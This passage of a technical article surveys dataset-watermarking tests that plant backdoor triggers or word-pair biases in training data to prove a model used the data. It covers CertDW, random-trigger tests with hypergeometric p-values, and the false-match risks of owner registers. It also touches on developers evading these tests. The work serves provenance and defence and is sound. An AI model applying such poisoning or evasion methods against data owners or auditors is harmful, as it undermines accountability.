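The number of comparison models limits how strong the evidence can be. If the accused model is just another clean model, it has a 1 in 21 chance of reacting more strongly than all 20 comparison models, or 1 in 101 if there are 100. A small p-value from the ownership test can't lower these chances, because it accounts only for randomness in the choice of pictures.

### What *CertDW* certifies

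*CertDW* (2025) includes the comparison with clean models in its test. It adds random noise to the owner's stamped queries and measures how consistently the suspicious model still gives the expected answer. It also measures how stable the predictions of 100 clean models are on ordinary pictures under noise. If the suspicious model scores higher than enough of the clean models, *CertDW* concludes that the developer used the dataset.

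Earlier tests assume that the model receives exactly the pictures the owner sends, but a developer's service might blur or otherwise alter them. *CertDW* proves that, under its conditions, changes up to a certain size can't overturn the result. This certificate protects an honest owner from a developer who tries to evade the test, but it doesn't protect an innocent developer from a forged trigger, because it doesn't establish where the trigger came from.

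The test's false-positive rate was 4% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 12% on traffic signs. At those rates, a positive result might be enough reason to investigate a developer whom the owner already suspects. But the rates are much too high for screening large numbers of models, because the test would wrongly flag 40 to 120 of every 1,000 clean ones.

### Drawing the trigger at random

The owner can offer a guarantee against false accusations if they choose the secret at random, as Bouaziz and colleagues do with the labels of their keys.

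Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, apply the idea to text. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and lightly edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test a model, they ask it for a quiz question 20,000 times and count how many of the secret pairs appear together unusually often in its answers. They then compare the secret pairs with all the pairs they didn't select.

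If the model learned nothing from the edited data, the secret pairs are no different from any others. Suppose there are N possible pairs, K of which pass the threshold in the model's text, and d of which are secret. The number of secret pairs that pass, Z, then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing d items at random from a bag. The p-value is

p = P(Z ≥ x)

where x is the number of secret pairs that did pass. If 1% of all pairs pass, we would expect two or three of the 250 secret ones to do so. Ten or more would happen by luck about once in 4,000 tests.

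This guarantee needs no assumptions about the model, because the randomness comes entirely from the draw of the secret. Without such a guarantee, a test can wrongly flag clean models more often than its stated significance level allows, as Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang found with STAMP, another text method. Their own method detected the watermark in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models at the 5% level.

The same approach would work for an image trigger. The owner would draw a random patch, and a judge would later draw 9,999 more in the same way and try all 10,000 on the model. If the model learned nothing from the marked data, the owner's patch would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working better than all the others. Someone other than the owner should supply the random numbers, so that the owner can't keep redrawing until they get a patch they like.

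A small p-value here means that the secret influenced the model. It doesn't show how, so the influence could have come through a broker's copy of the data or a watermarked starting model.

### Matching a pattern against a register of owners

An auditor who recovers a trigger but doesn't suspect a particular owner could compare it with a register of owners' triggers. The register would have to store the triggers themselves, not just hashes, because recovered patterns are rarely perfect and changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. But anyone who broke into the register could remove or activate every watermark in it.

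The auditor could compare the recovered pattern with the registered triggers by appearance, or try every registered trigger on the model. Trying them all would take about 10 million stamped queries for 100,000 owners at 100 pictures each, but would catch cases in which the recovered pattern works and looks nothing like the original.

*RaMark* (Che, Chu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search of this size for watermarks in generated tables of data, with 100,000 owners who each have a different watermark. A verification succeeds only if it both detects a watermark and identifies the right owner. This standard is much harder to meet than that of most image watermark experiments, which only require testing one trigger on one model.

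The risk of a false match grows with every comparison. If each has a probability p of matching by chance, the probability of at least one false match among N owners and k recovered patterns is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nk)

assuming the comparisons are independent. The table uses p = 1/10,000.

| Owners | Patterns tried | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
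| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The patterns tried include failed candidates and any shifted or resized versions that the auditor compared. To keep the overall risk below 1% with 1,000 owners and five patterns, p must be at most 0.01/5,000, or two in a million. A comparison with 100 clean models is far too small to show that p is this low.

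Simple triggers make the problem worse because different owners may choose the same one. If 100 owners each randomly picked a position for a 3×3 white square and one of ten target labels, the chance that at least two picked the same position and label would be about 42%. Overlapping squares could also set off each other's backdoors.

Random patterns can contain enough detail to identify an owner. Suppose each of the 27 colour values in a 3×3 patch is randomly set to 0 or 1, and the auditor recovers 24 of them correctly. An unrelated patch would match at least that well about once in 41,000 comparisons, so checking the recovered patch against 1,000 unrelated ones would still carry a 2.4% chance of a false match. With the 192 values in an 8×8 patch, even if the auditor recovered only three quarters correctly, an unrelated patch would have about a one in a trillion chance of matching as well.
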